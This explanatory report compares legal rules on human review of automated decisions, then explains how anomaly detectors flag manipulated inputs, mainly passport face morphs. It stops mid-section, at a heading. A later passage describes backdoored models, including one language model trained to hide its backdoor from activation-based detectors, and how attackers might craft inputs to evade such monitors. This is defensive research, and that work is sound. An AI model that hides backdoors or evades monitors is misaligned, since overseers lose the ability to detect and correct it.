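Laws that require a human reviewer differ in what the reviewer must be able to do and in how easy it is to prove that she did it. To compare them, suppose a doctor at a health insurer receives 50 denials proposed by software and approves them all at once without opening the patients' files. This example resembles the allegations against Cigna, except that its facts are undisputed.

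### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. In particular, they must enable reviewers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
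- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

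The doctor in the example is qualified, has the power to reject a denial and may have read a warning about automation bias. The provider could therefore have done most of what Article 14 lists. The insurer is at greater legal risk, because "necessary support" plausibly includes enough time to open a file. But neither article mentions review time, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The best argument against the insurer is that Article 14 sets a general standard of effective oversight, and approving 50 denials without reading the files does not meet it.

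The Act might not cover her work. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and public bodies' decisions on healthcare benefits, but does not clearly include a private insurer's handling of claims. The software also has to count as AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think that even a major German credit-scoring system probably doesn't. A program that only compares billing codes would have a good chance of falling outside the definition too.

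Laux and Ruschemeier criticise another exception, which lets providers decide for themselves that a system on the list poses no significant risk. One ground for deciding this is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. People may still defer to such a system because of automation bias, and the duty to make them aware of the bias applies only if the system is classed as high-risk.

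#### Two people for some biometric matches

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

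EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. The second person can check the first person's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing what the other decided. The Act's word "separately" suggests the latter, which is more likely to catch an error that the first reviewer missed, but the Act is not explicit about this.

#### When the rules apply

The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

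- **2 December 2027** for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private company could use an unchanged older system indefinitely.

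The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff who use AI. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Under a separate requirement, reviewers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows from the July 2026 text.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains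 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to invoke it.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made that riskier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. After a lender refused credit to a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If so, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender could say that its own staff had made the decision.

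The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two parts of its reasoning. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score as mere preparation would also have created a gap in legal protection. The applicant would have had no right under Article 22 against SCHUFA and could have questioned the bank, but the bank usually did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

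Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the judgment that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible for it has both formal and real power to decide differently. They therefore argue that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

For the doctor with 50 denials, the central question would be how strongly the software's proposal determines the result. If she approves nearly every proposal unread, her signature is a poor defence. But the judgment does not fit her case exactly. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the feared gap arose because each could point to the other. Here a single insurer runs the software and employs the doctor, so a court would have to decide more directly how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier consider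 that unsettled and add that an outsider can rarely prove whether a human really made a decision.

The test also has little to do with the quality of the review. A bank employee who studied every file and almost always agreed with an accurate score might look much like one who studied none.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change.

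### California's rule on insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), in force since January 2025, is more specific about what a reviewer must consider. As enacted, it forbids health insurers to let an AI system, algorithm or other software tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the provider who requested the care, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The rule covers reviews before, during and after treatment.

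The doctor in the example most clearly breaks this rule. She cannot have considered a patient's history or circumstances without opening the file, unless her screen showed the same information in another form. Arguing that its software is not AI would also do little to help an insurer, since the rule covers other software tools.

The rule would be harder to enforce against a doctor who opened each file for three seconds, because the law sets no minimum review time. The phrase "where applicable" is also open to dispute. An insurer might argue that the information on the claim is enough to judge a cheap laboratory test without the patient's medical history. The law requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, but not to measure how many wrong denials the doctors approve.

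### A regulator's conditions

The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, asks for more than any of these laws require. Its 2025 paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is best read as advice on making oversight work. The paper adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks to the people affected.

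Most of these requirements depend on the employer. The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and make sure they can override the system without fear of consequences. It also recommends regular external audits of both the reviewers and the software. Where reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

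A reviewer's intentions can affect results. EDPS describes experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A doctor whose employer rewards cleared cases could likewise approve too many denials despite having time, training and formal authority.

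The four sets of requirements compare as follows:

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California's rule | EDPS's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Required | Not enough if the software largely determines the decision | Required | Required |
| Authority | Required | Not specified | The professional must make the determination | Required, without fear of consequences |
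| Competence | Required | Not specified | Licence and relevant expertise | Required |
| Information | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output | Not specified | Recommendation, history and circumstances | Required |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No minimum | Enough for the task |
| Results | Covered only by the word "effectively" | Not measured | Review of the software, not of the doctor | Oversight must improve outcomes |

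### Does awareness of bias help?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly object that awareness of automation bias does little about its causes, which include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen, and whether reviewers are accountable for the outcome. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, staffing and working conditions. A provider could try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, which would not help a doctor who has ten seconds per case.

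The experiments described earlier give this objection some support, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a stricter reading of the existing law. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to check whether their measures work, and deployers should share this duty for the causes they control. They also want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. The standards should also cover under-reliance, because a provider worried only about automation bias might design a system that encourages reviewers to reject sound outputs.

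Enforcement would still be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to these requirements. One bad decision rarely proves bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and the time stamps of decisions.

It is sometimes unclear which decisions were wrong. In one example from researchers, a recruitment system is supposed to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The system has missed its target, but inviting one more woman would have closed the gap, and a reviewer could reasonably consider the selection fair. A second doctor with the full file can usually provide a better check on an insurance denial.

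### Can oversight requirements do harm?

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 such policies, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who approves the decision. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

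The low impact rating of Canada's passport face recognition shows how a human step can make software look safer on paper. EDPS shares Green's concern and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or knowledge of the system to challenge it. EDPS concludes that human oversight cannot repair a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and recommends public evaluation and approval before use.

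Green's case against relying on oversight as the main safeguard is strong, but he seems too pessimistic about what human reviewers can do. The field studies in Allegheny County and Colorado suggest that informed staff can use a model's scores well. Such results are compatible with his proposal, because an agency could present them as evidence that its form of review works.

### Reasons to keep the duty

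One reason to keep a human reviewer is accountability. If a named doctor must make the decision, a patient, court or medical board can ask her to justify it. But accountability can also fall on the wrong person. EDPS compares this with aviation, where blaming "pilot error" can hide poor training or badly designed controls. If an insurer sends the doctor 50 cases a minute, the insurer should share responsibility for the result.

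An appeal is also more meaningful with a human decision-maker, who can hear new facts and change her mind. When Article 22 permits an automated decision based on a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. This right does not require a human to approve every case in advance. In the Cigna case described earlier, a later review corrected the denial. Review before a denial matters more when patients are unlikely to appeal or cannot wait.

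The third reason, that people may have information the model lacks, has the most direct support from the field studies. This is a reason to prefer a duty like California's, which specifies the information a reviewer must consider, over one that requires only a qualified person with the power to overrule the model. The doctor who leaves 50 files unopened has that power, but she knows little or nothing about the patients beyond what the software has processed.

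## How does a detector recognise a manipulated input?

An anomaly detector can search for traces of known manipulations, measure how far an input departs from normal ones, compare it with a trusted second source, or verify where it came from. These methods miss different manipulations, so an agency can catch more by using more than one.

### Traces of known manipulations

The most direct method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of genuine and manipulated inputs. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, did this for CT scans altered by CT-GAN, a program that adds lung tumours to scans or removes them. They had 2,278 unaltered images but only 106 altered ones, so they made extra training examples by rotating, flipping and shifting the images. Their best classifiers identified altered scans almost perfectly. However, CT-GAN produced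 all the altered scans, so the study did not test whether the classifiers would recognise scans altered by other programs.

A detector trained on examples learns whatever features separate manipulated inputs from genuine ones. For face morphs, which are photos that blend two or more people's faces, those features may be one program's way of blending skin rather than anything that all morphs share. Ngan and Grother report that detectors which examine a single photo can be effective on morphs from software they were trained on, but are often very poor on morphs from unfamiliar software. Retouching or scanning a morph can also remove some of the traces of manipulation.

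A detector trained on labelled manipulations needs many examples, and it may not recognise a new kind of manipulation until somebody has caught enough cases to train it on.

### Departures from what is normal

A developer who has no examples of manipulation can build a model of genuine inputs and score how far each new input departs from them.

Suppose a vaccine store has two temperature sensors side by side. Their readings, measured from the usual temperature, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One day the sensors read (2, 2), and another day (2, −2). Every reading is two standard deviations from its mean, so checking each sensor separately would give the same result on both days.

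The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For readings *x* and *y* from these sensors, it is

*D*² = (*x*² − 1.8*xy* + *y*²) / 0.19

The same formula can be written as (*x* + *y*)² / 3.8 + (*x* − *y*)² / 0.2. The sum of the two readings varies a lot from day to day (its variance is 3.8), while their difference varies little (its variance is 0.2), so a large difference adds much more to the score than an equally large sum.

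| Readings | Score from the sum | Score from the difference | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If genuine readings follow a normal distribution, 1% of them score above about 9.2. With 9.2 as the threshold, the detector passes (2, 2) and flags (2, −2). It also flags (1, −1), although both of those readings are closer to their means than the readings in (2, 2).

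A photo contains many measurements, so developers usually reduce it to a shorter list of numbers before checking it for anomalies. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses the squared Mahalanobis distance as one of its anomaly scores, applied to a neural network's summary of what an inspection robot observes.

*SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) describes a morph detector trained without any morphs. The software separates a face photo into coarse and fine patterns, subtracts the smooth decline in strength from coarse to fine that is typical of natural images, and reduces what remains to a single score. Morphs should stand out because blending disturbs some of these patterns. The training faces were computer-generated, so even this detector learned what is "normal" from a substitute for real passport photos.

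A model of normal inputs needs a large, representative sample of genuine inputs, and it cannot detect a manipulation that stays within the normal range. For example, an intruder who raises both temperature readings by two standard deviations on an average day produces roughly (2, 2), which passes.

### Comparison with a trusted source

Some morph detectors compare the suspect photo with a second photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. Ngan and Grother find that these detectors perform more consistently across morphing programs, including unfamiliar ones. The detectors usually build on face recognition, so they compare the identities in the two photos instead of searching for traces of a particular morphing program.

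A passport office can also search its archive of past applicants. When someone renews a passport with a genuine photo, the search should return that person's old photos with very high similarity scores. If the photo is a morph, the scores should still be high but lower, and the search may match two different people. A first-time applicant's genuine photo should match nobody closely, but a morph of that applicant and an existing passport holder should match the passport holder.

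The second source can be a fingerprint or iris image instead of a photo. Some countries store these on the passport, and they are harder to manipulate because staff often collect them in person.

All these comparisons depend on a source the attacker could not alter. If an applicant obtained her last passport with a morph, comparing her new photo with the old one may reveal nothing. A comparison can also show that two photos differ but not why, so ordinary changes in a face can cause false alarms.

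### Proof of origin

An agency can check whether a file came from a trusted device and has stayed the same since, without inspecting its content. A camera or program signs the file by using a secret key to compute a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the code belongs to that file, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. Solaiyappan and Wen class signatures and watermarks as "active" detection because somebody has to add them before the file is sent, whereas "passive" detection works from the image alone.

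Germany relies on controlled origin for its passport photos. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *From when am I no longer allowed to bring a paper passport*, authorities stopped accepting paper photos on 1 May 2025. Applicants can have a photo taken at the authority, if it has the equipment, or go to a photographer, who uploads the picture to a secure cloud service. The applicant receives a printed code that the authority uses to download the photo. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, sets the requirements for certifying these cloud services and says the law behind the change particularly aims to prevent morphs.

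The system stops applicants from submitting their own edited files, but it relies on the photographer and the equipment being trustworthy. Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute that develops morph detectors, warns in *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* that morphing remains a major challenge despite the new rule. The institute has an interest in the question, but its concern is reasonable. Ngan and Grother point out that if someone holds a tablet displaying a morph in front of the lens, even a sealed photo booth would transmit an authentic photo of the morph.

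Signing devices can also have flaws. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that in September 2025 a forum user got a Nikon camera to put a valid signature on an image it had not taken. The cryptography was intact, but the camera should not have signed the image. Nikon suspended its photo authentication service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company confirmed it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

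Proof of origin needs trusted equipment from the moment of capture, and it cannot reveal a deception that happened before the file was signed. A missing signature is weak evidence of manipulation as long as most cameras do not add one. It becomes a useful reason to refuse a file only when everyone has a practical way to submit an approved file, as in Germany.

### Setting a threshold from genuine inputs

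A signature is either valid or not, but the other methods produce a score and need a threshold. Developers often set the threshold using only genuine inputs, because nobody knows how future manipulated inputs will score.

A passport office might score 1,000 photos that it knows to be genuine. If it will accept a false-alarm rate of 2%, it sets the threshold at the 98th percentile, so that 20 photos score higher. A new genuine photo of the same kind then has about a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold. This works for any score, even one that isn't normally distributed.

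The office needs to set the threshold, a step called calibration, using photos that the detector was not trained on. A model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so the training photos would get unusually low scores and the threshold would be too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore requires separate data for training and calibration.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a precise version of this procedure. When higher scores are more suspicious, each new input receives the value

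*p* = (1 + number of clean inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of clean inputs)

If 9 of the 1,000 clean photos score at least as high as a new one, *p* is 10/1,001, or about 1%. The office flags the photo if *p* is 2% or less. This rule gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, however good or bad the detector is.

That guarantee holds only on average over all the clean samples the office might have drawn, but the office has only one sample. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" sample can produce too many false alarms for as long as it remains in use. With 100 clean photos, the true false-alarm rate will be above 4%, twice the target, about 9% of the time. With 1,000 photos, this almost never happens.

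An office that wants more certainty can add a margin, as *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) does for a detector of manipulated images. Under its rule, an office with 1,000 clean photos would set the threshold so that 12 of them scored above it instead of 20. The office could then be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was no higher than 2%. With fewer than 149 photos, no threshold could give it that confidence.

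#### Hidden manipulations in the clean sample

A passport office cannot be sure that its clean sample contains no morphs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that hidden outliers usually raise the threshold, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more outliers.

As an extreme case, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 "clean" photos are unnoticed morphs, and that the detector scores every morph higher than any genuine photo. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile leaves 20 photos above it, all of them morphs. The other 30 morphs score at or below the threshold, so the office would miss about 60% of similar morphs in future, even though its detector separates the two groups perfectly.

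Some of the highest-scoring photos in the sample are probably genuine. Deleting these makes genuine photos seem more uniform than they are, which lowers the threshold and increases false alarms. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people examine a limited number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and remove only those that turn out to be outliers.

Even a perfectly clean sample lets the office measure only the false-alarm rate. To learn how many manipulated photos will score below the threshold, the office has to test the detector on manipulated photos.

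### When genuine inputs change

The guaranteed false-alarm rate applies to genuine inputs like those in the clean sample. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which roughly means that a new genuine input must be indistinguishable from another draw for the sample. If genuine inputs change after calibration, a different share of them may exceed the fixed threshold.

Ordinary changes in procedure can make a detector less reliable. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) printed and scanned both genuine photos and morphs. Printing turns colours into patterns of ink dots, paper scatters light, and the scanner adds noise. These steps alter the fine texture on which many morph detectors rely, even in a genuine photo. An office that calibrated its detector on digital files could not expect the same false-alarm rate on scanned prints. *World Model Failure Classification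 and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* lists similar risks for robots, including a new environment, different operators and worn hardware.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on email filters, gives a limit on how far the false-alarm rate can rise when genuine inputs change. If the target rate is α and the distribution of genuine inputs has shifted by ε (the total variation distance, or the largest change in the probability of any event), the new rate can be as high as α + ε. Suppose a passport office calibrates its detector to a 2% false-alarm rate, and a tenth of its genuine photos later come from a new type of phone. If the detector flags every photo from that phone, the overall rate rises to almost 12%.

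Monitoring the scores can alert the office to a change, but does not restore the guarantee. A sudden rise in alarms might also come from a wave of fraud, and the office may not be able to tell the difference from the scores alone. It has to investigate some of the flagged photos and, if they are genuine, collect a new clean sample and recalculate the threshold. *ConformalGuard* also calls for a fresh sample after every update to the detector.

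### Reading a neural network's internal activity

When a neural network processes an image, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, before the network gives its answer. A detector can examine these numbers instead of the image. This can help against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misreads them even though they look much the same to a person.

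*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for models that interpret images and text together. It adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features, in this case 64 at a time out of 32,768. The researchers ran 800 clean images and 100 adversarial ones through the model and selected the 256 features whose activity rose most in the adversarial images. SAEgis counts how many of these features are active in each part of a new image, averages the counts, and flags the image if the average exceeds the 98th percentile for clean images.

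SAEgis combines two of the methods above. It needs some known attacks to choose its features, but sets its threshold from genuine images alone. The researchers calibrated this threshold on only 100 images, which is too few to support the paper's claim that it "ensures" a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

Their own tests also show what happens when the genuine images change. In one test, a single-layer version of SAEgis was given medical images after its features and threshold had been set on everyday ones. Clean medical images activated more of the suspicious features than everyday images did, and the reported results imply that SAEgis wrongly flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images. When the features were chosen for a different attack, clean medical images activated fewer of them than everyday images did, so the threshold was too high and 34 of 100 adversarial images went undetected.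 Averaging over three layers reduced both problems.

An attacker who knows about such a detector may be able to craft an input that changes the model's answer while keeping its activations normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid reading activations. They ask instead whether trusted examples can explain the model's answer:

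1. They collect inputs on which they trust the model to work normally.
2. They make many slightly altered versions of the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
3. For each version, they measure the error on every trusted input and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct.
4. They calculate how closely the errors rise and fall together.

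Suppose a model labels a photo as an aeroplane. If it relied on the wings, small changes that disturb its recognition of wings will affect its answers for both this photo and trusted photos of aeroplanes. If it relied on a checkerboard pattern that someone had secretly trained it to associate with aeroplanes, its errors on this photo will be much less correlated with its errors on the trusted photos. A low correlation therefore suggests the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

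Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on such hidden triggers, known as backdoors, and describe their evidence on adversarial images as preliminary. In a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the method almost perfectly separated inputs containing the trigger from normal ones. However, that model had not been trained to evade this particular method, so a determined attacker might be better at avoiding detection.

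The method also needs a trusted set and much more computing than reading activations once. The researchers suggest picking out suspicious inputs with an activation-based detector, which needs less computing, and then applying their method to those. That saves computing, but any attack that evades the first detector never reaches the better one.

### Why unusual and manipulated are different

Most of these detectors measure indirect signs of manipulation, such as rarity, a difference between two photos, or an odd pattern of activity, which genuine inputs can also show. For example, a failing sensor in the vaccine store could produce (2, −2) without any tampering.

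Phone cameras make it harder even to define a genuine photo. *Deepfakes* (2025) argues that modern phones compute photos rather than just take them, because they merge several exposures and enhance the result by default. As a result, some detectors of AI-generated images fail on ordinary phone photos. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) counts a photo as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however much the phone processed it, and as fake only if a generative model created its content.

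The distinction between genuine and manipulated photos is becoming difficult to apply. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes phones whose zoom and night modes can invent details as they take the picture. In one example, the software's enhancement made a QR code unreadable. A driver who zooms in on a distant number plate after an accident could therefore send an insurer a photo showing characters that were not on the plate. The photo would be misleading evidence even though the driver had not manipulated it and a digital signature added after the processing would be valid.

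A successful manipulation need not look unusual. An attacker wants to change a decision, and can leave everything else about the input as normal as possible. For example, the tumours that CT-GAN added to scans had to look like real ones. Solaiyappan and Wen describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour.

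Some manipulated inputs look more normal than genuine ones. Fang, Boutros and Damer (2022), in *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct face photos. *SRL-MAD* notes that their work showed morphs can be easier to reconstruct than genuine photos, possibly because blending two faces smooths away irregular detail. A detector that flagged only large reconstruction errors, on the common assumption that networks reconstruct familiar kinds of images better than unfamiliar ones, would then tend to pass the morphs and stop honest applicants. *SAEgis* also tested reconstruction error as a warning sign and found almost no difference between clean and adversarial images.

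Attackers can also adapt to a detector once they know how it works. Wan and Yang's attackers had full access to the image classifier, but optimised their images only to fool it, not to avoid detection. A forger who can submit several versions of a photo and learn which ones are flagged could look for one that fools the classifier without being detected.

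## How often do detectors miss manipulation or raise false alarms?

To judge a detector, readers need to know its miss rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold, what the test data contained, and whether the developers had trained it on the kind of manipulation being tested. Published results often leave out at least one of these.

The evidence is best for face morphs, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public test of morph detectors since 2018. The best detectors now catch nearly every morph made with software covered in their training, but well under half of the morphs made with some other programs.

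### Morph detectors in 2020

Developers send their detectors to NIST, which runs them on its own photos. According to Ngan and Grother, these include photos that no developer has seen, and morphs made with both public and undisclosed methods. The morphs range from crude blends with obvious traces to ones in which a person can see little or nothing wrong.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported that early detectors working from a single photo generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 photos containing 100 morphs, such a detector would flag 99 genuine photos and find fewer than 12 morphs. Detectors missed far fewer morphs when NIST allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, but they would then flag 990 genuine photos.

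Software from the University of Bologna was an exception, missing only 5% of one set of morphs at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. NIST had made those morphs from secret source photos, but with techniques the university had developed. The software could not have memorised the faces, so it must have learned to recognise how they were blended.

NIST also printed some of the photos and scanned them back in, as happens in countries that accept passport applications by post. Most detectors had low miss rates on these scans, but only because they flagged most of them as morphs, including scans of genuine photos. The Bologna software instead missed many morphs it had caught as digital files, and its miss rate rose by 49%. Ngan and colleagues probably mean percentage points, since a 49% relative rise from 5% would be small.

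At the same threshold, some detectors raised fewer false alarms on higher-resolution photos but missed more morphs. An office using such a detector should therefore expect more false alarms and fewer misses if it sets the threshold using high-resolution photos and then receives lower-resolution ones. If it upgrades its cameras without resetting the threshold, it could miss more morphs, and staff might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

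Ngan and colleagues argued that a detector with many misses would still be better than none if it raised no false alarms. That is true as long as nobody takes a pass as proof that a photo is genuine.

### Familiar and unfamiliar morphing software

Single-photo detectors have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best could detect up to 100% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if they had been trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall to "well below 40%".

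In the office example, the same kind of detector might find all 100 morphs or fewer than 40, depending on which program the forgers used, and the office would not know which one that was. The first figure also describes the best detectors under the best conditions, so the product an agency buys may not do as well, even on familiar morphs.

Academic tests show the same weakness. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) describes a study by Colbois and colleagues in which detectors tuned to morphs from one family of software did poorly on morphs from the other two. One of the three families aligns and blends two photos, and the others use different kinds of image-generating neural network.

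New morphing methods keep appearing, so a detector that isn't updated can fall behind. By May 2026 NIST had added two that use diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop that single-photo detectors still have difficulty with new kinds of morph.

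Retraining a detector on each new kind of morph is an obvious remedy, but it can make the detector worse at catching older kinds. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports a warning from Guido Borghi, a researcher at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, that systems which keep learning from new data are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of what they learned before. An agency that updates its detector should therefore test it on old morphs as well as new ones.

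Detectors can also be trained on something more general than one program's output. At the same workshop, Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described SelfMAD, a detector trained on artificial traces of morphing instead of actual morphs. Her team found that this training helped it recognise unfamiliar and high-quality morphs. SelfMAD does not solve the other problems she listed, such as the wide variation among genuine photos and the serious consequences of false alarms.

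#### A low error rate from a developer's own test

Some recent results look much better than NIST's. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a single-photo detector with an average equal error rate of 3.58% across six kinds of morph. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a detector's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. At that threshold, the detector would miss about 4 of the 100 morphs in the example and flag about 354 genuine photos.

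That does not necessarily conflict with NIST's findings. An office that could not investigate 354 false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss more than 3.58% of morphs. The size of the increase depends on how much the scores of morphs and genuine photos overlap, which cannot be determined from a single equal error rate. An average over six kinds can also hide a poor result on one of them. The test also came from the detector's own developers, who built the detector to handle varied morphing techniques. A test on secret morphs better indicates how a detector will perform against a forger whose methods nobody knows.

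### What a trusted second photo adds

Detectors that compare the suspect photo with a trusted one depend less on which program made the morph. NIST found that the best of them were 72% to 90% accurate across different morphing programs. It did not give a false-alarm rate for that range, but in May 2026 Ngan reported that one of the leading detectors of this kind caught roughly 72% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

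The German company secunet has published two results from NIST's independent test of its two-photo detector. The detector caught 82% of high-quality morphs, including ones made by hand, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% at a rate of about 4%. Secunet chose which results to publish, so they probably show the product at its best.

Moving from the first setting to the second lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms. In the example of 10,000 photos, the change would catch 12 more morphs and flag about 297 more genuine photos, or roughly 25 additional false alarms for each additional morph caught. If only 10 of the 10,000 photos were morphs, there would be about 250 additional false alarms for each additional morph caught.

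Two-photo detection has improved steadily. In 2020, the best such detector in NIST's test missed up to 16% of morphs, depending on the dataset, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its miss rate was very high. Biometric Update's *Idemia, Secunet, Tech5 achieve high scores in biometric benchmarks from NIST* reports that an earlier secunet detector missed 16% of high-quality morphs in 2022 at a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The company's miss rate at that false-alarm rate has since fallen to 6%, assuming that the morphs were comparable.

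Newer figures may look worse because NIST has adopted a stricter standard. The summary table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms in the example instead of 99. A given detector will miss at least as many morphs at 0.3% as at 1%, and usually more, so a higher miss rate in the new figures than in the old 1% figures doesn't show that detectors have become worse.

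#### Where a second photo is available

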